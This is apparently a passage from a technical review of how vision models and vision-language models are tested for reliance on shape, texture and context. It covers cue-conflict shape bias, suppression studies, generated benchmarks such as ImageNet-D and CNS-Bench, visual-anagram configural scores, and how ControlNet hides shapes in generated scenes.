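In most of these models, the vision encoder processes the picture independently of the prompt, so the prompt can change only how the language model uses the encoder's features. If a different prompt changes the answer from "elephant" to "cat", the features must have contained information about both. A VLM's shape-bias score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and two published scores are comparable only if the prompts were similar.

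### What the ratio hides

Because the score leaves out all answers that match neither class, very different models can get the same result. Here is an invented example with 1,000 images:

| | Shape answers | Texture answers | Other answers | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 600 | 150 | 250 | 80% |
| Model B | 40 | 10 | 950 | 80% |

Model A recognises the shape in 60% of the images and model B in 4%. With 16 options, random guessing would produce about 63 shape answers and 63 texture answers, so model B does worse than guessing on both cues. Its score is also based on only 50 answers, so its standard error is almost 6 points, compared with 1.5 for model A.

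A model that picks among the 16 classes at random has a shape bias of about 50%, which is higher than that of any of the four original CNNs. So the score of a network with a strong texture bias can rise towards 50% if the network gets worse at everything, even if it learns nothing about shape. This may explain a result from Kim and colleagues, who stored the weights of several ResNets with fewer and fewer bits, from 32 down to 2. The networks became less accurate, and their shape bias on the cue-conflict images went up.

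The shape-bias score is more informative when reported with the shape and texture accuracies. On average, the VLMs given lettered options chose either the shape or the texture class for 78.9% of the images, with a shape bias of 61.6%, so they named the shape class for roughly 49% of the images and the texture class for roughly 30%.

### Objections to the images and the answer options

The texture images also contain shapes. In a picture crowded with clocks, for example, each clock has a round outline, a dial and hands. Style transfer carries pieces of these contours into the new image, along with the colours. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* gives the example of a boat covered in chair texture, in which parts of chairs remain visible. A network that answers "chair" may have recognised a chair leg by its shape, but its answer still counts as texture in the score.

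Kim and colleagues tested how cleanly cue-conflict images separate shape from texture. For many ImageNet-trained networks, they compared class-by-class accuracy on these images with accuracy on silhouettes and edge drawings. If the cues were cleanly separated, accuracy on the shape cue should correlate with accuracy on both silhouettes and edges. It correlated mainly with accuracy on edges, so the supposed shape cue reflects local contours more than overall form. Accuracy on the texture cue also correlated with accuracy on pure shape images, which shouldn't happen if the cues were separate.

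Another objection is that style transfer also fills the white backgrounds of the original object photographs with texture. In an image of an airplane with clock texture, the clocks cover the whole frame while the airplane takes up only part of it. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* argues that this favours the texture class in CNNs, which add up evidence from all positions, but it doesn't measure the effect. The closest test is a control experiment in the original study, where Geirhos and colleagues used silhouettes as masks so that the texture filled the object and the background stayed white. The 32 people who saw these images still leaned towards shape, and the CNNs had a weaker texture bias than they did with textured backgrounds.

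This suggests that texture in the background accounts for some of the original score. It is hard to say how much, because masking also gave each object a crisp outline and removed all the contours inside it. Geirhos and colleagues considered these images much harder to interpret than the main set. Kim and colleagues also object to the missing inner contours in a 2022 study by Tartaglini, Vong and Lake, which likewise filled silhouettes with texture.

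Many of the images are also hard to recognise. In one, elephant texture makes a keyboard unrecognisable, and in another a bear disappears among clocks. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both classes in a sample of the images. They got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. Agreement between participants, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level), was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. People may therefore choose the shape partly because they can't tell what the texture is. That can't be the whole explanation, because someone who recognised the two cues independently at these rates and picked one at random whenever both were clear would have a shape bias of about 71%, well below 96%.

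The icons that people clicked on may have contributed, because they showed the outlines of the categories. Someone who was unsure might have picked the icon that looked most like the image.

The last objection is to the restricted set of answers. A standard ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 classes, but the usual scoring considers only those that belong to the test's 16 categories. Suppose a network's first guess for an image with a cat's shape is "rabbit" and its second is "cat". Rabbit isn't one of the 16 categories, so the scoring records "cat", and the network gets credit for a shape it didn't identify. According to Kim and colleagues, CNNs named the shape or texture class for an average of 25% of the images when all classes counted, and for 50% under restricted scoring. The shape-bias score often changes much less. ResNet-50's is 19% with all classes and 22% with the restricted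 set, so this objection affects claims about how well a network recognises the cues more than the claim that ResNet-50 favours texture.

### Testing shape and texture on separate images

Kim and colleagues propose a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, which never puts the two cues in the same image. It uses ten ImageNet categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass and clock, and ten they recognise mainly by surface, such as strawberry and brain coral. Each category has 300 images, for a total of 6,000.

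To make a shape image, a program cuts the object out of its photograph, blurs the inside to suppress the surface pattern, and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, it takes small patches from the object's interior, away from the boundary, and rearranges them. The 66 people tested on these images recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

The scoring uses the full list of ImageNet classes and gives partial credit. If the right class is the network's first choice, the image scores 1; if it is second, 1/2; if it is hundredth, 1/100. The average over the N shape images is the shape sensitivity:

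Shape-Sens = (1/N) Σ 1/r

Here r is the rank of the correct class. Texture sensitivity is the same average over the texture images. A ratio of the two can still measure preference, but the separate values show how well the network recognises each cue.

The table compares the old score, computed with restricted answers, with the two new scores. BagNet-9 is the network that can only use patches of 9 × 9 pixels, and CMT-B combines a transformer with convolutions.

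| Network | Shape bias on cue-conflict images | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 7% | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| VGG-16 | 11% | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50 | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| CMT-B | 30% | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| InceptionV3 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-50 with strong adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

BagNet-9 is a useful check because it can't take in an outline, so it should fail on shapes and do well on textures, and it does. The last row shows that a higher score on the old ratio, shape bias, doesn't always mean better shape recognition. Training against worst-case pixel changes raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 74%, but the resulting network recognises shapes less well than the ordinary one. CMT-B has by far the highest shape sensitivity in the table but a shape bias of only 30%.

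On the new images, an ordinary ResNet-50 does about equally well with shapes and textures. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that it doesn't rely strongly on texture. But the shape and texture images show different objects, so the result depends on which categories they chose. With a harder set of textures, the network would have done better on shapes. Each image also contains only one cue, so the test measures what a network can recognise from shape or texture alone, which may differ from what it uses when both are present. The shape images, white contours on black, are also close to the edge drawings that Geirhos and colleagues had found too unlike photographs to settle the question. Kim and colleagues reply that CNNs get 46% of the shape images right with all classes allowed, compared with 4% for the shapes in cue-conflict images.

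The main evidence offered for the new test is that it gives the expected results. All four families of training methods that should increase shape preference did so significantly on this test, whereas the cue-conflict images showed a significant effect for only two. This is reasonable support, but it assumes the expectation is correct. The result also depends on the choice of categories, because none of the four effects was significant with less distinctive ones.

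### The suppression study

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, published in September 2025, abandons cue-conflict images. It argues that a choice between two cues shows which is more conspicuous, while the accuracy lost when a cue is removed shows how much a model relies on it. The researchers weakened shape, texture and colour in turn and measured how much accuracy people and networks lost.

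To disrupt shape, they cut the image into a grid of square tiles and shuffled them. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall form but leaves large parts intact. A 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the parts, because its tiles are only about 37 pixels wide. To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths the fur on a cat's back but doesn't average across the border between the cat and the sofa. To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

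They also measured how selective these operations are. On average, the bilateral filter left 52% of the fine variation in the image and 80% of the edge structure, a better trade-off than Gaussian blur, which left 35% and 66%. Shuffling on the 6 × 6 grid left all of the fine variation and 18% of the edge structure.

The test set had 800 photographs in the same 16 categories, mostly those that a trained ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph, again for a fifth of a second. They answered by clicking on written category names instead of icons, and had an extra button for images they couldn't make out. A network was counted as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 50%. The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

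| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

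ResNet-50 with basic training, the kind of network the original claim was about, kept 79.5% of its accuracy when most of the fine texture was removed. It kept only 27.6% after the 6 × 6 shuffle, which left the surface pattern inside each tile intact. If the network had relied on surface patterns alone, the shuffle should have reduced its accuracy only slightly. The researchers conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, meaning contours and parts such as an ear or a wheel. They also conclude that this dependence isn't built into the architecture, since a modern training recipe raised the accuracy the same network kept after the shuffle from 27.6% to 61.8%. CLIP came closest to people in every column.

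The pattern also held across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, where the average class kept 62% of its accuracy with smoothed texture and 24% after the 6 × 6 shuffle. The shuffle did more damage in 88% of the classes. The exceptions included corn, zebra, guacamole and stone wall, which have distinctive surfaces. When two cues were weakened at once in a further experiment, networks kept the most accuracy with only shape left intact, less with only texture, and almost none with only colour.

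The cue a network relies on depends heavily on what it has to tell apart, and the cues' order of importance changed outside ordinary photographs. When ResNet-50 was trained on five collections of satellite and aerial images, smoothing the texture hurt performance much more than it did with photographs, probably because fields and residential areas differ mainly in their surface patterns. On most of the five medical collections, removing colour caused a large drop in performance.

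The case for local shape has two weaknesses. First, the operations differ in strength, so the columns aren't directly comparable. The bilateral filter left half of the fine variation, while the shuffle left less than a fifth of the edge structure, and a stronger filter would have lowered accuracy more. Second, shuffling creates new edges where the tiles meet. To check for this, the researchers drew only the tile borders onto unshuffled photographs. With an 8 × 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 54.0% with the borders alone and 6.9% after a real shuffle, so the borders caused about half of the loss. The researchers are right that such artefacts can't explain all of it, but broken shapes account for less than the main table suggests.

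### What is left of the original finding

The strong form of the claim, that ImageNet-trained CNNs recognise objects by texture and mostly disregard shape, doesn't fit the suppression results. The cue-conflict results still stand, because the two experiments measure different things. A network can classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant and still recognise an ordinary cat by its contours when the fur pattern is removed. The suppression study also offers an explanation for the original scores. If CNNs rely on local contours, and the texture images contained them, the networks would have classified the images by texture for that reason.

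The evidence still supports a weaker claim, that these CNNs depended more on local detail than people do. Flaws in the images don't easily explain the difference, since people and networks saw the same images, and people mostly chose the shape while networks mostly chose the texture. The suppression study also supports this claim, despite its title. When the texture was smoothed, people lost 2.1% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost 20.5%. But the network also lost more than people did from every other alteration, so the figures show general fragility as well as a dependence on texture.

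The best evidence for VLMs comes from a shape-matching test, which doesn't set shape against texture or score models by a ratio. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski, 2025) tested eight VLMs by showing them a shape and asking which of three others was identical to it. The shapes were irregular patches taken from photographs, and most didn't correspond to any nameable object. With white shapes on black, the models got 91% to 100% right. Putting a texture behind a plain black shape lowered this to between 74% and 95%, and giving the shape a texture as well lowered it to between 67% and 89%. When the shapes were also rotated, the range was 55% to 79%. People made almost no errors in any version. Changing textures therefore interfere with shape recognition in these models, which date from 2024 and 2025.

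The shape-bias score can't tell us whether a model that relies on shape uses the whole arrangement of parts or only a few distinctive contours. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) found that training on stylised images raises the shape bias considerably but barely improves recognition when only the arrangement of the parts distinguishes two objects.

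## Generated images that change background, material or the arrangement of parts

Diffusion models can put a cat in a swimming pool, make it out of leather or rearrange its parts into another animal. Style transfer can't make these changes, though it can cover the cat with elephant skin. Researchers study context and material by changing a few words of the prompt, and shape by generating two pictures from the same set of pieces, so that only the arrangement differs.

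### Unusual backgrounds, textures and materials

The simplest way to vary one factor is to keep the object's name in the prompt and change the words around it. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) did this in *ImageNet-D* with Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator. "A backpack in the wheat field" changes the background, "A knitted backpack" changes the texture, and "A backpack made of leather" changes the material. They combined 113 object categories with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, and used the object named in the prompt as the correct label.

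The large CLIP model ViT-L/14 named the right object in 94% to 96% of the resulting pictures, compared with 75% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. Image generators tend to draw the named object large and in a typical form, which probably made it easier to recognize.

To make the test harder, Zhang and colleagues kept only the pictures that four models all got wrong. Three were versions of CLIP, including ViT-L/14, and the fourth was an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. Generated pictures don't always match their prompts, so graduate students then checked that each one still showed the right object. In a second round, online workers said whether they could recognise the object in each picture and whether someone could use it as that object. The team hid an obvious example, a picture of something else and some repeats among the pictures, and discarded the answers of anyone who got these wrong. The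 remaining workers reached 91% agreement on a sample of the final images.

The finished test has 4,835 images, of which 3,764 vary the background, so the overall score mostly reflects backgrounds. The largest reported drop in accuracy is 60 percentage points, for a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) that scored 72.1% on ImageNet and 12.0% on this test. ResNet-101 fell from 67.7% to 12.6%. Some wrong labels clearly match the setting. CLIP ViT-L/14 labelled a bench in a swimming pool "swimming trunks" and a plunger on a badminton court "tennis racket".

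### How selection inflates the drop

CLIP ViT-L/14 would score zero on the finished test because the team kept only images that the model had misclassified, although it had classified about 95% of the full pool correctly. This selection also lowers the scores of other models that tend to make the same mistakes, but by less.

The selected images are also a small part of the pool. Zhang and colleagues later trained a network on 111,098 generated images that the selecting models had classified correctly, so the 4,835 test images are at most about 4% of the total. If the share is exactly 4%, a new model that classifies 20% of the test images and 98% of the others correctly would be right on about 95% of the whole pool. A model can therefore score very low on ImageNet-D and still have almost no difficulty with unusual backgrounds in general.

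Zhang and colleagues address part of this problem by testing models they had not used to select images. They varied the number of selecting models from one to eight and found that images missed by more of them were also harder for three other models: CLIP ViT-B/16 and two early VLMs, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. The effect levelled off after four selecting models. The errors are therefore not limited to the selecting models, but the new models are not fully independent of them. CLIP ViT-B/16 is closely related to three of the selecting models, and LLaVA uses one of them, ViT-L/14, as its vision encoder.

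Errors that carry over to new models also don't show what makes the images hard. The most useful evidence on this comes from a control in the same paper, where the team applied the same selection to ordinary ImageNet photographs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | All ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-D | ImageNet photographs selected by failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0 | 21.9 | 11.1 |
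| LLaVA | 79.3 | 49.7 | 41.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8 | 72.0 | 65.2 |

Selection alone lowered accuracy more than selection combined with unusual backgrounds and materials. The photographs may be harder partly because some have wrong labels. This kind of selection would pick out mislabeled images, while the human checks on ImageNet-D were meant to remove them. Even so, the drop on ImageNet-D can't be used to measure how much an unusual background reduces accuracy.

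The VLM scores also need correcting for chance, which is 50% because LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 chose between only two options. The wrong option was the incorrect class that CLIP ViT-L/14 had rated highest. LLaVA's 49.7% is therefore at chance, and its 36.3% on unusual materials is well below it, perhaps because its own encoder had already confused the image with the wrong option. MiniGPT-4 kept about 57% of its margin above chance.

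The pictures may also be hard because they are generated. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a small ResNet on the easy generated images, its accuracy on ImageNet-D rose from 8.6% to 27.9%. The same number of extra ImageNet photographs raised it only to 10.4%. On ObjectNet, a collection of real photographs with varied backgrounds, training on the generated images gave accuracy only 1.3 points higher than training on the extra photographs. So most of the gain was specific to pictures from this generator or to these combinations of object and setting.

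Zhang and colleagues also found that training methods that make ResNet-50 more robust to noise and blur don't help on ImageNet-D. One method lowered the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 81.7 to 70.3, but accuracy on ImageNet-D fell from 10.2% to 9.4%. They conclude that ImageNet-C doesn't represent real robustness. However, a ResNet-50 was one of the four models used to select the images, which partly explains the low scores for networks of this design.

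### Newer tests with matched controls

A change of prompt usually alters the whole picture, including the object's pose and position. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, avoid most of this by training a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, for each combination of class and change. With θ for the generator's own weights, the adapted generator has the weights

θ* = θ + s · θ_LoRA

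The number s sets the strength of the change, such as the amount of snow. The adapter stays off for the first quarter of the denoising steps, when the coarse layout forms, so images generated from the same starting noise show nearly the same scene at different values of s, with s = 0 as the control. The published set covers 100 ImageNet classes, eight styles and six kinds of weather or airborne dirt, at five strengths each.

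At high strengths the object can disappear, so the team removed some pictures. It didn't use the tested classifiers' errors to choose them. Its filter compares each picture with the class name and with its own control, using the features of CLIP and of DINOv2, a transformer trained on images without labels. On hand-labelled pictures, this filter caught 88% of those that had lost their class and wrongly removed 12% of the good ones. An older filter that only compared pictures with text caught 90% but removed 36% of the good ones, most of them difficult. Losing those difficult pictures made ResNet-50's accuracy drop look too small, whereas the unfiltered set made it look too large.

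Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and found that their ranking can depend on how strongly the images are changed. With the painting style, the standard vision transformer did best among the compared architectures when the change was mild but fell behind when it was strong. With the cartoon style, many classifiers failed suddenly at a particular strength, possibly because they started predicting the ImageNet class "comic book", which is a defensible answer.

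The same team compared training methods on one transformer design using relative corruption error, where lower is better and AlexNet scores 100. Training on labelled ImageNet photographs gave 93, and adding a much larger labelled collection gave 72. Three methods that first learn from ImageNet without its labels gave 64 (DINO), 67 (MoCo v3) and 73 (MAE). Dünkel and colleagues conclude that self-supervised training, which uses no labels, helps more than extra labelled data, but this is true only of DINO and MoCo v3. DINO's lead is also somewhat uncertain, because the filter relied on DINO's successor and may have kept pictures that suit related models.

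Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that, even with matched pictures, a request for snow can change other things that usually accompany snow. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), a comparison of VLMs and people, uses a stricter method for backgrounds. An image generator makes only the new scene, and a program then blends it in behind the original object, whose pixels stay the same. For textures, a generator first gives an object, such as a golden retriever, a slimy surface while largely keeping its shape. A program then mixes the original and altered pictures in 20 steps, from mostly original to fully slimy.

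Generators also often fail to produce unfamiliar arrangements. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), only about half of 158 attempts to show an object facing an unusual direction gave a usable picture. The study passes its ordinary pictures through the same generator without changing the correct answer, so if a model does worse on the unusual pictures, the cause can't simply be that they are generated.

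None of these methods measures directly how strongly a model relies on context. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, do so by erasing the object and leaving its usual companions in place. In a photograph of a desk, for example, they could erase the keyboard but keep the monitor and mouse, and then ask a VLM whether there is a keyboard. A wrong "yes" might come from the desk, from traces of the edit or from a habit of saying yes. They therefore ask about an unrelated absent object, such as a giraffe, in the same edited picture:

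context reliance = error on the erased object − error on an unrelated absent object

Erasing an object can still leave visible traces where it stood. Mohammad and Younis tested placebo edits on two models, and these moved the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did. Context reliance, measured on 100 edited pictures, predicted which of 18 VLMs would report absent objects in unedited photographs, beyond what their general tendency to say yes explained. Resisting context also differs from ordinary accuracy, since the models' ranking by errors about random objects correlated at −0.15 with their ranking by errors about absent objects that the scene suggests.

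### How visual anagrams work

To test whether a model uses shape, a researcher needs the opposite control, keeping surfaces and surroundings the same and changing only the arrangement. This is possible with visual anagrams, which are pictures that show one thing as they stand and another when they are rotated or their pieces are rearranged. *Visual Anagrams* (Geng, Park and Owens, 2023) introduced a way to make them with an ordinary diffusion model and no extra training.

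Suppose the picture should show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. At each denoising step, the program gives the noisy picture to the network with the prompt "wolf" and gets a prediction of the noise. It then rearranges the pieces of the same noisy picture and gets a second prediction with the prompt "elephant". Next it moves the pieces of the second prediction back to their original places, so that both predictions refer to the same pixels, and averages the two. Finally, it removes a little of the averaged noise and starts the next step. In general, with N arrangements v_i and prompts y_i, the combined prediction for the noisy picture x_t at step t is

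ε̃ = (1/N) Σ v_i⁻¹( ε(v_i(x_t), y_i, t) ), summed over all arrangements i

Here ε is the network's noise prediction, and v_i⁻¹ undoes the rearrangement. Each step makes the picture look more like a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

The method works only for some changes, because the network is trained to remove noise whose values are independent from pixel to pixel. Rearranging pixels keeps these values independent, but resizing or smoothing would mix neighbouring pixels and produce noise the network was not trained on. Geng and colleagues show that, among linear changes, all orthogonal changes, and no others, preserve the noise's distribution. These include rotations, flips, jigsaw rearrangements and colour inversion.

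They also use DeepFloyd IF, which works directly on pixels, instead of Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, where each value stands for a small block of pixels. Rotating this version moves the blocks but doesn't turn their contents, so a straight line can come out as a row of short strokes.

Another problem with averaging is that the average of two different noise predictions varies less than either one. If the predictions were independent and each had a variance of 1, their average would have a variance of only ½. In *Diffusion-based Visual Anagram as Multi-task Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) try to correct this by adjusting the variance of the combined prediction.

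### The configural shape score

In the anagram study from the previous section, Doshi and colleagues used this method to make 72 pairs of pictures. Each pair shows two of nine animals: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. The prompts specified a painting with a simple black paint texture on a grey background. The program divides each picture into a 4 × 4 grid of square pieces, and a randomly chosen rearrangement of those pieces gives the second animal.

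Someone who knew only what was on each piece, and not where it went, would have to give the same answer for both pictures, and so could get at most one of them right. The study therefore counts a pair only if the model recognises both animals:

configural shape score = pairs with both animals right / all pairs

Random guessing among nine animals gives a score of 1/81, or 1.2%. Unlike shape bias, this score doesn't rise just because a network gets worse at using texture.

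The team tested 86 pretrained networks. For each picture, it compared a network's scores only across the ImageNet classes that belong to the nine animals, so a network could be counted as correct even if its highest-scoring class among all 1,000 was something else. The table shows some of the results.

| Network | Main training | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | images with captions | 77.8% |
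| EVA-CLIP G/14 | images with captions | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | images without labels | 61.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | images with class labels | 23.6% |
| ResNet-50 | images with class labels | 16.7% |
| BagNet-33 | images with class labels | 5.5% |
| BagNet-9 | images with class labels | 2.8% |

Transformers trained on captions or without labels scored highest, and the best of them approached the human score. People saw each picture for three quarters of a second, followed by noise, and then clicked on one of nine icons. With only 72 pairs, a score of 78% has a standard error of about 5 points, so small differences between networks could easily be due to chance. The two ViT-B/16 networks, however, differ by 54 points, with almost equal ImageNet accuracies (75.0% for the one trained on captions and 76.4% for the one trained on labels).

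This comparison doesn't prove that the training method caused the gap. SigLIP and DINOv2 were also trained on far larger collections of images, which probably included many paintings. A network trained only on photographs might fail on these pictures because it doesn't recognise a painted wolf, even if it can use the arrangement of parts. Testing the same networks on ordinary paintings of the nine animals in the same style would help separate the two explanations. More data is evidently not enough for every network, since ResNets trained on about a billion images weren't among the study's top scorers.

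The two pictures also differ slightly in local content. Rearranging the pieces creates new edges where they meet, and a network might recognise the animals from these. Doshi and colleagues checked this with the patch-limited BagNets, including a version with patches 33 pixels wide. All three scored below 6%, so the patterns at the edges seem to carry little usable information. The networks also receive only the central 224 × 224 pixels of each 256 × 256 picture, which trims the outer pieces, and each arrangement has different pieces on the outside. The low BagNet scores make it unlikely that this difference matters much.

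A rotated anagram avoids the seams. *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images* (Boger and Firestone, 2026) used such pictures, including one that looks like a dog in one orientation and a boot in the other, to study how people perceive living things. The journal's published assessment warns that intermediate cues to configuration may remain even in these images. An anagram test shows that a viewer uses more than the contents of the pieces, but the viewer could be using the arrangement of a few neighbouring parts rather than that of the whole animal.

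### The attention experiments

The patches of a transformer exchange information through a step called attention. Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in selected layers of DINOv2-B/14, which uses a grid of 16 × 16 patches, to find out how far information has to travel when the network classifies anagrams. Each patch could use only patches within one or two steps of itself in one condition, and only patches further away in the other. A separate summary token, which the network uses to produce its answer, kept access to all patches.

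Restricting attention to nearby patches lowered the configural shape score sharply in the middle layers and less in early and late layers. Restricting it to distant patches changed the score little or not at all. In the label-trained ViT-B/16, whose score was already low, restricting attention to nearby patches made less difference. Doshi and colleagues conclude that exchanging information between distant patches in the middle layers enables a network to recognise the arrangement of parts.

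The two conditions differ in the number of patches kept as well as in distance. Within one step, a patch keeps at most 5 of the 256 patches, including itself, and within two steps it keeps at most 13. The other condition removes only those nearby patches and keeps more than 240. The first condition could therefore do more harm simply because it removes more information. A fairer control would keep the same number of patches at random distances. The difference between layers is better evidence, because the restriction removed the same number of patches in every layer but did most of its damage in the middle layers.

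A second analysis, which also works for networks without attention, supports the conclusion. The team measured how similar a network's internal features were for pictures made of the same pieces and for pictures of the same animal. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, pictures with the same pieces were the most alike. Soon after the midpoint, showing the same animal began to increase similarity, and by the last layers sharing pieces had no effect. In ResNet-50, pictures with the same pieces stayed more alike through the last layer. Across all networks, the last-layer similarity between pictures of the same animal correlated with the configural shape score at 0.80.

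In *When Models See Wholes*, a conference abstract from May 2026, Doshi, Fel and colleagues add that networks with high scores keep information about position intact into deeper layers, and again find that the middle layers are essential.

### Why shape bias doesn't predict the score well

Across the 86 networks, the configural shape score and shape bias have a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variance in the other. Doshi and colleagues found that training on stylised images, training against worst-case pixel changes, and keeping only the strongest responses in each layer all raised shape bias but hardly changed the configural shape score. Shape bias also rose when they masked the texture in the background of the test images, without changing the networks.

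A model may need only a few contours, such as an ear or a tail, to classify a cue-conflict image by shape, but the two animals in an anagram have to share the same contours.

The configural shape score also predicts other results better than shape bias does. It has a correlation of 0.81 with robustness to noise, compared with 0.62 for shape bias, and of 0.76 with a test of whether networks rely on the object or its background, compared with 0.32. Part of this advantage is expected, because shape bias measures only a preference, while the configural shape score measures performance, and strong networks tend to do well on many tests.

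### What the two designs can show about context and shape

ImageNet-D was meant to reveal a dependence on context, and individual errors suggest one, such as the answer "swimming trunks" for the picture of a bench and a pool. But the finished test has no picture of the same bench in a park, so a wrong answer could come from the pool, from an odd-looking bench or from the way the pictures were selected. The unselected pictures are more informative. CLIP ViT-L/14 named about 94% of the objects with unusual textures and materials, so it didn't need their normal surfaces. It could have used their shape or their setting, because the prompts for these pictures left the setting open and the generator may have supplied a typical one.

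Anagrams can't test reliance on context, because every animal stands against plain grey. They give much stronger evidence about shape, since a network that ignores arrangement can't recognise both animals in a pair. But they measure only what a network is able to do, and one with a high score may still use fur or a sofa to recognise a cat in an ordinary photograph. The correlation of 0.76 with reliance on the object suggests that networks with this ability depend less on backgrounds, but it comes from comparing different networks and doesn't show that one causes the other. For VLMs, the erased-object test measures dependence on context more directly, because it removes the object and keeps the setting.

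## How diffusion models hide a shape in a scene

A visual anagram needs two prompts, one for each arrangement of its pieces. Hiding a letter in a picture of a village takes one prompt, which describes the village, and a control image, often a black shape on white, which guides where the picture is light and dark. Whether people can see the letter depends on a few numerical settings the researcher chooses.

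### How ControlNet uses the control image

Most of these pictures come from Stable Diffusion combined with ControlNet, which Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023) introduced in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Suppose the prompt is "a medieval village" and the control image is a 512 × 512 pixel picture of a capital E. Stable Diffusion compresses a picture this size into a 64 × 64 grid, so each cell stands for a block of 8 × 8 pixels. At each denoising step, the network uses the current grid, the step number and the prompt to predict the noise. After the last step, a decoder turns the grid into a full-size picture.

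The denoising network has an encoder of 12 blocks, a middle block, and a decoder of 12 blocks. The encoder shrinks the grid in stages to 8 × 8, and the decoder enlarges it again. Skip connections carry the encoder's features directly to the decoder, preserving information about position despite the shrinking.

ControlNet freezes this network and adds a trainable copy of the 12 encoder blocks and the middle block. A small extra network converts the E into features c on the same 64 × 64 grid, which enter the copy together with the noisy picture. The copy's outputs are then added to the main network's skip connections and middle block. For a single block F, with original weights Θ and copied weights Θ_c, the calculation is

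y = F(x; Θ) + s · Z₂( F(x + Z₁(c); Θ_c) )

Here x is the block's input and y is its output. Z₁ and Z₂ are small layers whose weights are all zero when training starts. The factor s is the conditioning strength. The original equation omits s, which is equivalent to setting s = 1. This is also the default in a widely used software library, according to Hugging Face's *ControlNet* documentation. At s = 0, the second term disappears and Stable Diffusion draws an ordinary village.

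ControlNet trains on captioned pictures with matching control images, and it learns to predict the noise, as diffusion models usually do. Because Z₁ and Z₂ start at zero, the add-on changes nothing at first, and random values can't damage the copied weights. When Zhang and colleagues started these layers from random values instead, the results were only about as good as those of a much smaller add-on. They also found that the generator suddenly starts to follow the control image, usually within 10,000 training steps.

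### Prompt guidance

The prompt has a strength setting of its own. At each step, the program makes one noise prediction with the prompt, ε_p, and one with an empty prompt, ε_u, and then exaggerates the difference between them:

ε = ε_u + β (ε_p − ε_u)

With β = 0 the prompt has no effect, and with β = 1 the program uses the prompted prediction unchanged. *Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022) explains that above 1, each step also moves away from what the network would draw without a prompt. Hugging Face's default is 7.5. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) wrote the same rule as (1 + w)ε_p − wε_u, so their w is β − 1, and w = 6.5 is the same setting as β = 7.5. They found that stronger guidance improves individual pictures but reduces the variety among them. Hugging Face warns that a high setting can also lower image quality.

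Guidance can change how visible the hidden letter is, even if s stays the same. If the control image shifts both predictions by the same amount d, the shift cancels out in their difference, and the final prediction contains d once, however large β is. Raising β then strengthens the village relative to the letter. But if the program applies the control image only to the prompted prediction, the final prediction contains βd, and at the default setting the letter has 7.5 times as much influence. This is an approximation because real shifts depend on the prompt, but Zhang and colleagues also observed very strong guidance when they added the control to the prompted prediction alone. A published conditioning strength is therefore hard to interpret without the guidance setting and the way the program combines the two.

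The maker can also choose at which steps control starts and stops. A student project, *Visualizing Conditioning Signal Influence in ControlNet*, found that the control image influences structure mostly in the early steps, when the coarse layout forms.

### Why QR-code networks work so well

Each kind of control image needs its own trained ControlNet. One trained on edge drawings places the edges of objects along the given lines, so the outline of an E is likely to produce an object shaped like an E. To hide the letter, the generator has to treat it as a pattern of light and dark, which it does when guided by a ControlNet trained on QR codes.

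A QR code is a grid of dark and light squares. To read it, a phone only has to detect whether each square is darker or lighter than its surroundings, and the code contains enough spare data to tolerate some errors. A dark square can therefore be a doorway, a hedge or a patch of shadow. A control network that learns to produce scannable pictures has to get the average brightness of each square about right, but the detail inside the square can follow the prompt. If a user replaces the QR code with an E, the network treats the letter's strokes the same way. In a village scene, for example, it puts darker roofs and alleys along the strokes.

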